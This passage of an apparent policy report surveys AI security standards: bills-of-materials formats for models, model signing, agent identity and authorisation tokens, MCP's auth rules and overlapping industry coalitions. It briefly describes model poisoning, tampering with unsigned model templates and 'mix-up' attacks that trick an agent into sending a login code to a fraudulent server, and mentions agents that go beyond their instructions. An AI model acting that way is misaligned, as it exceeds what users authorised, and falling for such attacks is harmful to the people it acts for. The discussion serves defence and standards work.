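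| Formal recognition | ISO/IEC 5962:2021, which predates the AI fields; a draft based on 3.0 is with ISO | ECMA-424, June 2024; second edition, December 2025 |
| How it describes AI | Separate sets of fields ("profiles") for models and datasets | A model is one type of component, with its own documentation fields |
| Usual strength | Licences and provenance | Managing vulnerabilities |
| Price of the formal text | 135 Swiss francs for the draft | Free |

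Both communities wrote and released their formats before asking a standards organisation to adopt them. The SPDX community submitted its finished text under ISO/IEC's procedure for publicly available specifications. The resulting draft, ISO's *Information technology — SPDX® Specification V3.0* (2026), includes a notice to voters that it doesn't fully follow ISO's drafting rules and no longer has to. OWASP took CycloneDX to Ecma International, an industry association. Ecma's general assembly approved version 1.6 on 26 June 2024, according to OWASP's *CycloneDX v1.6 now an Ecma International standard*.

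The ISO route gives SPDX more official standing, but it is slow. The ballot on version 3.0 opened on 16 March 2026, 23 months after the community released it. Six weeks before the ballot opened, Bennet (2026) had already presented a release candidate for the next version, with updated AI and dataset profiles, in *What's new in SPDX 3.1*. Voting has closed, but ISO still lists the standard as under development. Ecma's current edition covers CycloneDX 1.7 (Ecma International, *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification*, 2025).

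The formats record many of the same facts about a model. SPDX's AI profile has fields for the type of model, the industry it serves, its energy use, its limitations and the standards it complies with. An OWASP tool that produces CycloneDX files for models on Hugging Face collects licences, configuration details and documentation text, according to *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026).

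*AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (2025) found that SPDX 3.0 matched its list of AI security needs better than CycloneDX 1.6 did, although CycloneDX has the stronger reputation for security work. It also found that neither format had proper fields for whether a model file is safe to open (some file types can run hidden code), for later modifications such as compression, or for the results of security tests on the running model. The comparison used the paper's own framework and dates from October 2025, before Ecma adopted CycloneDX 1.7, so it isn't conclusive about CycloneDX.

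### What gets lost in conversion

Tools can convert files between the two formats, but the converted files lose some information. Anchore's *Format Conversion*, the documentation for the popular open-source tool Syft, warns that the formats can't represent all the same fields. It recommends keeping a master copy in Syft's own format, which in practice means maintaining a third format.

The insurer's model names and version numbers would probably survive, but more specialised information is more likely to be lost. *BOMs Away! Inside the Minds of Stakeholders* (2023) gives the example of stating how complete a list is. CycloneDX had a dedicated way to do this, whereas SPDX at the time allowed it only in a comment. A person can read the comment, but a program that looks for incomplete lists will probably miss it.

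Generating both files from scratch doesn't solve the problem. *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (2026) tested tools that can write either format and found that they could give inconsistent results for the same project. When gh-sbom and Syft listed C and C++ packages, their consistency score was 32 per cent in SPDX and 9 per cent in CycloneDX. Part of the reason is that gh-sbom gets its data from different sources depending on the format, so the gap isn't entirely due to the formats' design. The study covered ordinary software, and I expect AI fields to convert no better because they are newer.

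### How volunteers wrote the SPDX fields for AI

*Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (Rajbahadur, Gallaba and colleagues, 2025) describes how SPDX gained its AI fields. A working group formed in 2021 and held weekly online meetings that anyone could join. By May 2024 it had met 82 times and 92 people had taken part, though only 20 came to more than six meetings. The group made decisions by consensus and has published recordings of its meetings since April 2022.

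The group considered 103 possible fields and kept 36. The study lists 20 for models and 18 for datasets, a total of 38, perhaps because two fields appear in both. Only 11 are compulsory. Early drafts required much more, but practitioners objected that most organisations don't keep such detailed records. In response, the group dropped plans to list every possible form of bias, for instance, and added a single field for known biases.

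Outsiders also influenced the text. A question at a conference led the group to replace free text about energy use with structured data that programs can search. During a year of public consultation, people proposed 20 changes to the AI parts through the project's code repository, and the group accepted 16.

Rajbahadur and colleagues then checked the result in several ways:

- They interviewed ten practitioners from outside the group, without showing them the proposed fields. SPDX 3.0 could hold everything the practitioners asked for except details of configuration and deployment, which the group had postponed.
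- They compared the fields with regulation. SPDX could represent 13 of 14 pieces of information that the EU's AI Act requires when companies register high-risk systems or tests of them. It had no explicit way to record who took part in testing.
- A team at a large multinational software company tried the fields on its own paperwork in 2024. They covered everything in the company's ethics and legal checklists, and 60 per cent of the fields in its existing model cards, which are short documents describing a model.

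The authors took part in the work they assess. Bennet co-chairs the SPDX group on AI, and Kate Stewart works for the Linux Foundation, which sponsors the format. Two authors made the comparison with regulation and two others reviewed it. All four had also written SPDX's guide to the new fields. They recruited the ten interviewees through their professional networks. The company's trial is more independent, because its own staff ran it. The authors also acknowledge their limits and call CycloneDX a credible alternative.

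The 13 matches concern registering a system, which is a different duty from protecting it, so they don't show that an SPDX file would help a company meet the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act.

All these checks test whether the fields can hold the information people want, so a format can pass them without anyone using it. Filling in the fields is still a lot of work. In the company's trial, automated searches could fill only 40 per cent of the fields for models from other suppliers. *AIGen* (Pepe and D'Amici, 2026) described tools for producing SPDX 3.0 files automatically as scarce, more than two years after the format's release. *AIBoMGen* (2026) reports that adoption of AI bills of materials remains limited in both formats, and that having two sometimes incompatible standards can confuse developers.

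### Governments accept both formats

The American government has never chosen between SPDX and CycloneDX. *Survey of Existing SBOM Formats and Standards* (2021), by the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, identified three widely used formats: SPDX, CycloneDX and SWID, an ISO/IEC format. In July 2026 CISA and 17 partner agencies dropped SWID from the list because it wasn't widely used for SBOMs. They named the other two and told organisations to accept any format that is widely used, interoperable and machine-readable.

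CISA's guidance adds no special fields for AI and refers readers to the G7 document for AI-specific fields. The G7 agencies don't prescribe a format either. They ask authors to record which format they used, and mention SPDX and CycloneDX only in an example about licences. Both documents are voluntary, although CISA notes that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to include an SBOM in their technical documentation.

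This neutrality suits suppliers, who can keep their existing tools, but buyers and toolmakers have to support both formats. The neutrality also removes a reason for the two communities to merge, since neither risks losing government customers. CISA does suggest using SPDX's licence identifiers in files of either format.

### How model signing works

The hash in the insurer's file has a weakness. An attacker who can replace the model may also be able to replace the file that lists its hash. A digital signature prevents this, because the attacker can't produce a valid one without access to the producer's signing key or account. Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper by an industry group also known as CoSAI, describes the process:

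1. The producer computes a hash of each file in the model, including the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer, which splits text into pieces the model can read.
2. The producer puts the hashes in a list, called a manifest.
3. The producer signs the manifest and publishes the signature alongside the model.
4. Before loading the model, the user checks that the signature is valid and comes from a producer they trust. They then recompute the hashes of the files on disk and compare them with the manifest.

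If an attacker changes a single number in a weights file, the file's hash no longer matches the one in the manifest. If the attacker also updates the manifest to match, the signature check fails. Hashing each file separately also saves time, because a computer can hash several files at once and a user can check only the files they need.

Producers can sign with a long-lasting private key, but anyone who steals the key can sign malicious models with it. Sigstore, an open-source signing system, reduces this risk by issuing certificates that expire quickly and are tied to the signer's online account. It also records each signature in a public log.

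Like a plain hash, a signature can't reveal poisoning that happened before the producer created the signature. Signing only some of the files also leaves the others open to tampering. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through the templates and other files that accompany a model, which developers often change after signing the weights. Signing the whole release and checking it when the model runs would block the attack, but the paper reports that developers on open model hubs rarely do this.

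Compressing a model causes a similar problem. Many users run a "quantised" copy, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory. The original signature doesn't match the copy, so whoever made the copy has to sign it, and users have to decide whether to trust that signer. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) examines this mismatch.

### From working code to a specification

Much of the work on signing took place in the AI/ML Security Working Group of the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), a Linux Foundation project. In October 2023, Google drew on its earlier work with OpenSSF to propose protecting models with Sigstore and SLSA, a framework for securing the way developers build software (Google, 2023). Developers from Google, NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer then led work on a signing tool. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues,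 2025) announced the tool's first stable version, released on 4 April 2025.

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) formalised the format on 25 June, about three months after NVIDIA began signing its models. ISO/IEC normally publishes a standard before companies start using it. The OpenSSF developers could test the format on real models before formalising it, but a company that wasn't involved early had less chance to object to the design.

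CoSAI endorsed the OpenSSF format in September 2025. In its paper, CoSAI considered several alternatives for the manifest, including SPDX, and concluded that they all did more than a signature needs. This verdict wasn't independent, because Mihai Maruseac of Google, who chairs the OpenSSF working group and its signing project, was also an editor of the CoSAI paper. Eoin Wickens of HiddenLayer and Martin Sablotny of NVIDIA also contributed to both efforts. The overlap did save CoSAI from inventing a rival format.

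The two groups also plan to add information to the signature file, such as a model's version and the sources of its training data. An AI bill of materials can already record this information, so companies could end up keeping the same facts in two places, with no rule about which to believe if they differ.

Adoption is further along among producers than users. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* states that the company signs all models it publishes in its NGC catalogue. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) also lists Google's Kaggle among the hubs that have integrated the format, but the integration it describes is a prototype. Both companies helped create the format, so their use of it is weaker evidence of demand than an outsider's would be. Red Hat, which also contributed, ships a tool that checks signatures.

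In *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, Kliukovkin (2026) found that people still have to set up checks by hand when a system downloads a model to run it. Kliukovkin has proposed automatic checks for KServe, a widely used open-source platform for running models. In Kliukovkin's tests, computing the hashes during the download added less than 0.1 per cent to delivery time, compared with up to 53 per cent for a separate check afterwards.

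The OpenSSF group has also taken on a coordinating role. In *2026 Q1 AI/ML WG and model signing project* (2026), it notes that similar AI groups keep starting up and winding down, and says it wants to be the central place for news from all of them. ETSI's draft directory attempted something similar.

### Why listing has two formats

According to NTIA's 2021 survey, people had used the SBOM formats at different stages of a program's life and for different purposes. Lawyers checking licences and security teams looking for vulnerable code needed different information. By the time AI models became a concern, each format had its own users and tools, so extending the formats was easier than asking everyone to switch.

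The two communities also worked on AI at the same time. The SPDX group had been meeting for about two years when CycloneDX 1.5 added support for machine learning. *Leading SBOM Standard CycloneDX Now Incorporates Machine Learning* (Doerrfeld, 2023) reported the addition in September 2023. SPDX 3.0 followed in April 2024. Having two formats helped users who needed to list a model in 2023, because they didn't have to wait for SPDX 3.0.

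Since then the formats have converged in scope but not in structure. SPDX 3.1 is due to cover hardware, services and safety, and CycloneDX already covers hardware, services and cryptography. The original reason for having two formats is therefore weaker, but switching has probably become harder as the number of tools has grown. A merger is conceivable, since OMG says that ideas from another SBOM project, 3T-SBOM, passed into SPDX through people who belonged to both projects.

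Signing was easier to unify because few producers were signing models, so there were few existing files and tools to support. The OpenSSF format also works with several existing key management systems, so companies didn't have to replace theirs. It still has competitors. Projects such as KitOps package models the same way as other cloud software and sign the package, and *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* cites a draft submitted to the IETF for certifying a model's history from training data to output.

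## Seven groups at work on the security of AI agents

A company can check a model's signature to find out who released it, but when an AI agent uses that model to act for someone, the services it contacts need more information. In an August survey of AI security efforts, the security vendor Zenity (2026) named seven groups working on agents: CoSAI, OWASP, the benchmarking consortium MLCommons, the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), NIST, the Open Secure AI Alliance and TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee. Zenity found "no visible coordination between most of them" and warned that the groups would probably produce incompatible standards.

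### What an agent has to prove

An employee might ask an agent to book a trip to Madrid. The agent then contacts an airline, a hotel and the company's expense system. Each service has to check which agent is calling, who it acts for, what it may do and whether anyone has withdrawn its permission.

NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, warns against the easy and common practice of giving the agent the employee's password. The airline's logs would show only the employee, so nobody could tell whether the employee or the agent had booked a flight to the wrong city. The agent could also do anything the employee can, such as cancelling next month's flights.

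A better option is a token, a small digital credential that a login server issues and other services can check. CoSAI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) recommends tokens that name both the agent and the user. For the Madrid trip, the main fields might look like this:

| Field | Example | What the airline learns |
|---|---|---|
| act.sub | booking-agent-17 | Which agent is calling |
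| sub | employee-4821 | For whom it acts |
| authorization_details | One return flight to Madrid, up to €400 | What it may do |
| exp | 10:05 | When the permission ends |

If the agent passes the hotel search to a second agent, the second agent should get a narrower token, perhaps one that lets it look for rooms but not pay. Under CoSAI's rule, permissions may shrink at each step but never grow.

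Now suppose the employee cancels the trip at 10:01. If the company can revoke the agent's token and every token derived from it, the booking stops. Otherwise the agents may be able to carry on until 10:05. This is why CoSAI wants such tokens to last only seconds or minutes.

### The protocol already in use

Agents also need a common way to connect to these services. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released as open source in November 2024, lets an airline describe what its system can do in a form that any compatible agent can use. *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure* (McCaffrey, 2026) calls it the standard way to connect agents to outside tools and data. McCaffrey works for Microsoft and helps maintain MCP, but NIST also puts MCP first among the standards it is considering for agents.

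Anthropic gave the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to the Agentic AI Foundation, which the Linux Foundation set up in December 2025 with projects from Anthropic, Block and OpenAI. The move may have changed little in practice. According to mcp.directory's *MCP Foundation 2026*, a Linux Foundation legal entity now owns the specification, but Anthropic says the decision-making process is the same as before. A group of core maintainers planned the latest version, and no national standards body had a vote.

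MCP's security rules rely on two older standards. OAuth lets a program act for a user without the user's password, and OpenID Connect adds a way to confirm who has logged in. Earlier versions of MCP used OAuth too. The maintainers tightened the rules in six places in the version of 28 July 2026, 20 months after MCP launched.

One change deals with "mix-up" attacks. If the booking agent logs in to both the airline and a fraudulent hotel site, the hotel site can trick it into confusing the two login servers and sending the airline's login code to the fraudster. Agents now have to check which server issued a code. McCaffrey calls this check mandatory, but Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, explains that it applies when the server includes its name in the response. Some servers may not include it.

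The new version also explains how an agent can request a refresh token, which it can exchange for new access tokens during a long task. An agent waiting overnight for a cheaper flight needs one. But the 10:05 expiry time then gives much less protection, because the agent can get another token. The company has to revoke the refresh token as well.

Tabata stresses that companies have used all of these ideas with OAuth for years. MCP therefore became popular before its rules caught up with ordinary practice. Many installations were further behind. CoSAI reported in *After RSAC 2026 the MCP security question everyone kept asking*, a post after a large security conference, that most installations had no way to trace a request from the user through each server to the final action.

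### What the groups have published

CoSAI's paper is guidance for companies, and the coalition labels it as outside the standards track. Its main advice is to extend the login systems a company already has instead of adding separate "agent-only" ones. The recommended order is to register every agent first, then move the riskier ones to short-lived tokens, and only then deal with chains of permission that cross company boundaries.

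The paper is inconsistent in places. Its summary proposes a short-lived identity for each agent, while the main text recommends one that lasts for the agent's whole life. CoSAI probably means a permanent name with temporary credentials, but two companies could easily read it differently. The paper also tells companies to eliminate shared accounts, then describes a "crew" of agents that share one.

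Seven months earlier, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Agentic AI Identity and Access Management* (2025) took almost the opposite position under almost the same title. It argues that OAuth, OpenID Connect and SAML (another login standard) are inadequate where many agents work together. It proposes a purpose-built system with decentralised identifiers, which don't depend on a central login provider, and verifiable credentials, which are signed statements about their holder. The system also includes a directory for finding agents and a way to manage their sessions everywhere at once.

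NIST has several projects on agents. In February 2026 it launched a programme to support industry standards, open-source protocols and research (*Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*). The closest it has come to a text on identity is *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper that consists largely of questions, such as whether an agent's identity details should be fixed or change with each task, and how an agent can prove that it has authority for a particular action.

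The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the programme for a November talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST plans to follow it with a laboratory demonstration using commercial products. Its cybersecurity centre is still collecting comments (NCCoE, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*) and has begun a series of blog posts. The second, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), appeared in October. But NIST (2026) has finished general guidelines on protecting tokens from theft and misuse, which companies can apply to agents now.

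Companies that want a list of NIST controls for agents will have to wait. NIST's main catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, applies to information systems in general. An overlay adapts it to one kind of system by selecting the relevant controls and explaining how to apply them. In August 2025 NIST proposed five overlays for AI, including one for single agents and one for groups of agents. Almost 16 months later, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* outlines only one of the five, the overlay for predictive AI.

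That page's name follows an executive order of 29 September 2026, which required federal agencies to write "super intelligence" and "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". NIST left its older documents unchanged. Its February paper therefore uses "AI agents" while the web page for the same project uses "SI agents", so a search for either term alone will miss some of the work.

The change also affects NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). The document deals with agents that go beyond their instructions without any attacker directing them. That is mainly a safety problem, although the agencies recommend many ordinary security practices.

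OWASP's earlier work covers accounts used by software in general. Resilient Cyber's *Identity is the agentic AI problem* summarises OWASP's 2025 list of the top ten risks for "non-human identities", which include credentials that last too long, accounts with too much access and failure to close accounts that nobody needs. These risks all apply to agents, but the list doesn't cover one agent delegating a task to another. The OWASP GenAI Security Project released an Agent Control Standard on 1 September 2026, after Zenity's survey.

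The Open Secure AI Alliance has a broader aim. Its *AI security has to be built in the open* includes a diagram of an agent system with seven layers, and identity is part of one of them. The alliance's only proposal open for comment, SAFE, is about sharing reports of AI incidents. Kerravala (2026) reported in *Open Secure AI Alliance Expands at Black Hat* that the alliance also presented open agent-security tools in August.

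TC260 has moved quickly. In spring it consulted on a guide for users of OpenClaw-type agents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity standard practice guidelines for deployment and use of openclaw-type intelligent agents* (2026). On 1 July it released a guide to deploying and using agents, which covers everything from the first assessment to decommissioning, according to USITO's *TC260 Released Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guideline*. Later that month it drafted another, on how agents interact with each other and with outside tools. The draft's subjects include identity authentication and access control, according to MLex's *China seeks views on AI agent interaction security standard* (2026).

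The IETF and the OpenID Foundation are also important, although Zenity doesn't count them among the seven. The IETF wrote the OAuth extensions that CoSAI uses for exchanging tokens, describing permissions in detail and revoking access. Flanagan (2026) reports in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that participants at the IETF's San Francisco meeting discussed agent identity in the groups on OAuth and on identities for software, and in a session on tracing what agents do with delegated authority. The OpenID Foundation (2025), which maintains OpenID Connect, has described what companies can already use to secure agents and which problems remain.

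| Body | Main text | Status | Identity and authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoSAI | Paper on agent identity, March 2026 | Finished guidance | Extend existing login systems; name both agent and user |
| Cloud Security Alliance | Paper on agent identity, August 2025 | Finished guidance | Build a new system with decentralised identifiers |
| NIST | Concept paper, February 2026 | Draft; demonstration planned | Mostly questions; favours building on existing standards |
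| OWASP | Non-human identity list, 2025; Agent Control Standard, September 2026 | Both released | The list warns of excessive access and long-lived credentials |
| Open Secure AI Alliance | SAFE proposal, August 2026 | Open for comment | SAFE covers incident reports; identity appears in a general diagram |
| TC260 | Draft guide on agent interaction, July 2026 | Consultation due to close on 12 August | Recommends authentication and access control |
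| MLCommons | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear whether it has a text on identity |
| IETF | OAuth extensions and new drafts | Some finished, others in progress | Defines token formats and how to exchange or revoke tokens |
| OpenID Foundation | White paper, October 2025 | Finished | Reviews existing tools and sets an agenda |

### Real conflicts and harmless repetition

The clearest conflict is between the Cloud Security Alliance and CoSAI. Under CoSAI's approach, the company's own login server could issue the booking agent's token, and the airline would check the server's signature. Under the alliance's approach, the agent could instead show a verifiable credential linked to a decentralised identifier. If the airline's software supports only one of these, it will turn away agents that use the other.

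The two designs can be partly combined, because CoSAI accepts decentralised identifiers as one of several formats. They differ mainly on whether agents need a separate system. CoSAI has the stronger case for the expense system, which belongs to the employee's company. The company already manages its employees' logins, and a second system would give it another set of accounts to close when someone leaves.

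The airline's case is harder because it may never have dealt with the company before. CoSAI itself says that registering every agent in advance doesn't scale to open settings. It suggests that services check a signed, time-limited credential with each request. This is fairly close to what the alliance wants. The alliance may therefore be right about agents with no prior relationship, even if companies should keep their existing systems for internal use.

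NIST and CoSAI also differ in emphasis on human approval. CoSAI recommends it for irreversible or high-impact actions. Fisher and Galluzzo warn that people who get too many requests start clicking "allow" without reading them. A company can follow both by asking the employee to approve the final payment but not every search.

Much of the other advice is repeated, but most of the repetition is harmless. CoSAI and NIST both want agents to have their own identities, limited permissions and short-lived credentials. OWASP's list describes the weaknesses these measures address. A security manager who reads all three will spend extra time but won't get contradictory instructions.

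### What nobody has settled

NIST's plans have a large gap, as the Madrid trip shows. Booth and colleagues limit the first project to agents inside organisations, where the owner has more control, and exclude external agents from untrusted sources. For the airline, the booking agent falls into this excluded group. Fisher and Galluzzo acknowledge that consumer services may struggle even to tell an agent from a human. They point to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops replacements for passwords, but its work on agents is at an early stage.

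Services also lack a common format for the claims agents send them. *Agent Credentials*, a proposal in CoSAI's working group, lists two ways to package these claims and three kinds of identifier. An airline that wanted to accept every combination might have to support six, and the fields inside can also differ. According to the proposal, this forces companies to build custom connections and prevents agents from working across company boundaries.

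Revocation is also harder outside the company. CoSAI recommends a central service that cancels every token derived from a revoked one, but the employer can't make an airline or a hotel's agent subscribe to it. For external agents, CoSAI recommends at least limiting what they may do and for how long. In the example, that caps the damage at one flight of up to €400, but the agent could still buy the flight after the employee cancelled the trip.

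Privacy has received less attention. Flanagan asks why we want to identify agents at all, and how identifying them affects the people they act for. The airline needs the employee's name to issue a ticket, but an agent that shows the same token everywhere would also reveal the employee's identity to a price comparison site, which doesn't need it. CoSAI mentions data minimisation but puts consumer privacy outside its general scope.

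### Is there really no coordination?

Zenity's claim holds up fairly well for citations. CoSAI's reference list has seven entries: three IETF standards, two NIST documents, the EU's AI Act and one of its own papers. It doesn't include the Cloud Security Alliance's paper, which had been available for seven months. The two papers conflict on OAuth, and a reader who finds both gets no explanation of why.

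Booth and colleagues list six standards they are considering, and none comes from the other six groups. CoSAI had not yet published its paper at that point, but the alliance had. When Fisher and Galluzzo returned to the subject in August, they mentioned work by the IETF, FIDO and the OpenID Foundation, but again nothing from the other six groups. Most of the links between the groups are to NIST, whose documents CoSAI cites and OWASP's crosswalk covers.

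Shared authors are also hard to find. CoSAI doesn't credit any of the four people who wrote NIST's concept paper. The groups have more contact through companies. For example, NVIDIA sponsors CoSAI and launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, and an Anthropic employee co-chairs the CoSAI committee that approved the identity paper. Zenity has also joined CoSAI, according to NHIMG's *CoSAI and agentic AI standards*, so its employees can raise the problem inside one of the groups it criticises.

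Some groups have ways to talk to each other. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) includes technical meetings and studies of what existing standards lack, and anyone could answer its requests for comment. The requests drew over 600 responses, some of which may well have come from the other groups. But CoSAI and OWASP wouldn't learn what the other is writing by sending comments to NIST.

China does have channels to the other government-led efforts, so Zenity goes too far in seeing no meaningful one, formal or informal. SESEC (2026), which represents European standards bodies in China, took part in TC260 meetings that began on 31 March. People at Chinese companies also submit drafts to the IETF, such as *Security Requirements for AI Agents* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026) and *Security Evaluation Benchmark for AI Agents* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2026). These drafts are proposals by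 individuals, not agreed IETF texts, and attending a meeting isn't the same as influencing a standard.

A bigger problem with Zenity's account is that it says the six groups other than TC260 are each building their own work on agent identity and authorisation. The Open Secure AI Alliance's open proposal is about incidents, and NIST is still deciding what to demonstrate. CoSAI and NIST both rely on OAuth and on SPIFFE, an open-source system that gives programs short-lived identities, so they can recommend compatible technology even if they ignore each other's papers. The groups writing advice are often insular, but the protocols they rely on are much less fragmented than one would expect from seven separate groups.

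### Will the early choices stick?

Zenity worries most that incompatible protocols will become fixed before anyone reconciles them. NIST launched its initiative partly because it also feared a fragmented ecosystem. Security Informed (2025) carried a similar warning, about agents that can't work securely across platforms and companies, when the OpenID Foundation published its paper. CoSAI's *Who's Minding the Agent?* says that the companies deploying agents most aggressively are setting patterns that "will be difficult to change later".

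MCP's history gives some support to the opposing view, that early choices can be corrected and that variety helps people find out what works. Its maintainers launched it without a committee's permission, and developers adopted it anyway. *Governance as Infrastructure* (Nwodo and Garg, 2026) reports that in July the maintainers removed the opening exchange between an agent and a server, along with the session identifier. Maintainers can evidently still make large changes to a popular protocol 20 months after its launch.

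Such changes will be slower from now on. Companies asked for more stability, and under a new policy the maintainers must wait at least twelve months between marking a feature as outdated and removing it. If they find a badly designed security feature this month, it could remain in the protocol until at least December 2027.

The groups also had a good reason not to choose a single design early. In February, NIST was still asking whether an agent's identity should be permanent, and CoSAI's answer a month later was ambiguous, so any answer the groups agreed on then would have been a guess. The Cloud Security Alliance's ideas are also worth trying between companies that have no prior relationship, where OAuth's advantages are smaller.

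The seven groups could keep writing separate guidance for now, but the format of credentials that cross company boundaries needs agreement soon. If CoSAI and NIST give different advice on human approval, a company can try one approach and switch next month without asking anyone. It can't change a token format alone, because the airline, the hotel and every other service would have to change too. The IETF and the OpenID Foundation are better placed than most of the seven to get agreement on a format, because they already maintain the standards that these credentials use.

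Products could settle some of these questions first through their default settings. In September, Jadhav (2026) reported in *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* that NVIDIA's Open Agent Safety Platform already has controls for agents' identity and delegated authority.

In China, the government may settle them by law. TC260's July guide only recommends safeguards, but MLex's *China advances AI-agent governance with draft security guide, mandatory standard* reports that the country has also approved a project for a mandatory national standard on agents. If that standard prescribes how agents must identify themselves, companies operating there will have to support that method, even if a better design becomes the norm elsewhere.

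## Company coalitions and the two groups called AI-ISAC

NVIDIA belongs to several coalitions, and Google, Microsoft and Anthropic each belong to many of the groups working on AI security, so one might expect those groups to know each other's plans.

### Four coalitions

More than a dozen companies launched CoSAI in July 2024. According to MeriTalk, its "premier" founding sponsors were Google, IBM, Intel, Microsoft, NVIDIA and PayPal. Eight others joined them, including Amazon, Anthropic, Cisco and OpenAI. The standards consortium OASIS hosts the coalition. According to CoSAI's *Mission and Scope*, sponsors get representation on the governing board and the technical steering committee, so paying companies have a say in what the coalition works on. CoSAI's *Coalition for Secure AI Marks First Anniversary* (2025) reported more than 45 partner organisations. Meta became a premier sponsor in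 February 2026.

The Frontier Model Forum is older and smaller. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023 to work on the safety and security of the most capable models. In March 2025 its members agreed to share information with one another about threats, vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities. The forum also joins other groups in its own name. NIST (2024) lists both the forum and Google as members of its AI consortium, so Google took part both directly and through the forum.

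Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026 to find flaws in software, and used it to release a powerful model, Claude Mythos Preview, to a restricted group. The project's main purpose is to use AI for defence, not to protect AI systems.

NVIDIA launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July 2026, with Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among its first partners. About five weeks later NVIDIA handed the alliance to the foundation (Campus Technology, *Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation*, 2026), and new members now enrol there. Techzine's *Open Secure AI Alliance moves to the Linux Foundation* says that the foundation offers a neutral home for the work. That matters to NVIDIA's competitors, who might hesitate to give code to a programme that NVIDIA controls.

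The alliance wants defenders to have models and tools they can inspect, change and run on their own machines. Its first proposal is SAFE, the Shared AI Findings Exchange. Organisations would report AI incidents and near misses to SAFE in confidence, and it would warn anyone affected and turn recurring failures into recommended controls.

### Counting who belongs to what

Zenity's August survey covers 18 initiatives, including these four. Its author works for a company that sells security for AI agents, and so has a commercial interest in drawing attention to the subject. The survey sorts the initiatives into five groups:

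- six that write standards and recommended practices
- four that governments lead
- three that defend infrastructure, two of them with AI
- three that build open-source tools
- two that share information or test systems

The survey gives no general rule for choosing the 18. It explains one exclusion, saying that it left out Project Tapestry, an effort to train open models, because the project aims to stop a few companies or countries from controlling advanced AI. It includes ROOST, which works on content moderation, although none of the other 17 address that subject. As with ETSI's directory, a different author could reasonably have reached a different total.

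By Zenity's count, Google and Microsoft each take part in ten of the 18 initiatives and Anthropic in eight. Some of these entries rest on weak evidence or on work streams inside a larger group, so the true figures could be lower. They could also be higher, because four of the newest initiatives had no public list of members.

The totals alone don't show how many initiatives any two companies share. Google and Microsoft are each in ten of the 18, so they must share at least two, but Google and Anthropic, with ten and eight, could in theory share none.

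The older coalitions share a core of large companies. CoSAI's anniversary release names Google and Microsoft as premier sponsors, MeriTalk's list of founding sponsors includes Anthropic, and all three companies also founded the Frontier Model Forum. Of the three, only Microsoft belongs to the Open Secure AI Alliance. Zenity says the Alliance has more than 100 other participants, although the survey's own timeline gives it between 37 and 52 members.

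### Shared members, separate plans

On the day NVIDIA launched the alliance, Microsoft joined it and also announced EXTRA, a programme in which outsiders try to break AI systems to find weaknesses. Zenity describes both projects as responses to the criticism that AI companies do too much of their safety testing in-house. The two may complement each other, since EXTRA tests systems and the alliance builds tools, but Microsoft's involvement in both did not produce a shared plan.

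The groups' different aims partly explain this. CoSAI writes advice for companies that use AI, the Frontier Model Forum serves the developers of the most capable models, and Glasswing finds bugs. A company can have good reasons to join all three, and the groups have little they could merge.

Some companies stay apart because of rivalry over open models. The Linux Foundation's *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026) argues for models that anyone can download and examine. An alliance built on that argument is a poor fit for Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell access to their best models without releasing the weights. The Open Secure AI Alliance says on its website that when many organisations can build on capable models, competition extends to "chips, applications, and services", which suits NVIDIA well because it sells the chips. Zenity writes that the alliance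 "excludes" the three companies, but they may not have wanted to join. The dispute isn't an absolute barrier, since Microsoft belongs to both camps.

A company may also send different people to different groups. The CoSAI participants whose job titles are public tend to come from security teams. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, spoke at one of its conference sessions this year, according to CoSAI's *Coalition for Secure AI Unveils New Agentic Identity and Security Research*. When Meta joined, its spokesman was a director of product management for security, as SalesTechStar's *Meta Joins Coalition for Secure AI as Premier Sponsor* reports. The Frontier Model Forum's work on dangerous capabilities probably requires different specialists. If so, Anthropic could belong to both groups without its two delegations ever sharing what they learn, though a few names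 are weak evidence for this.

Confidentiality is an obstacle to sharing some kinds of information. A company that tells its competitors about an unrepaired flaw risks a leak or a lawsuit. In the United States, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from liability when they share information about cyber threats, and from antitrust claims when they work together on security. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Wiley Rein, advises companies to check whether the Act covers a new scheme before they join it.

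But confidentiality can't explain why CoSAI's paper on agent identity doesn't mention the Cloud Security Alliance's paper on the same subject, which was already public. Shared sponsors don't help much if nobody has the job of checking what other groups have published.

### The case for new coalitions, and what they have produced

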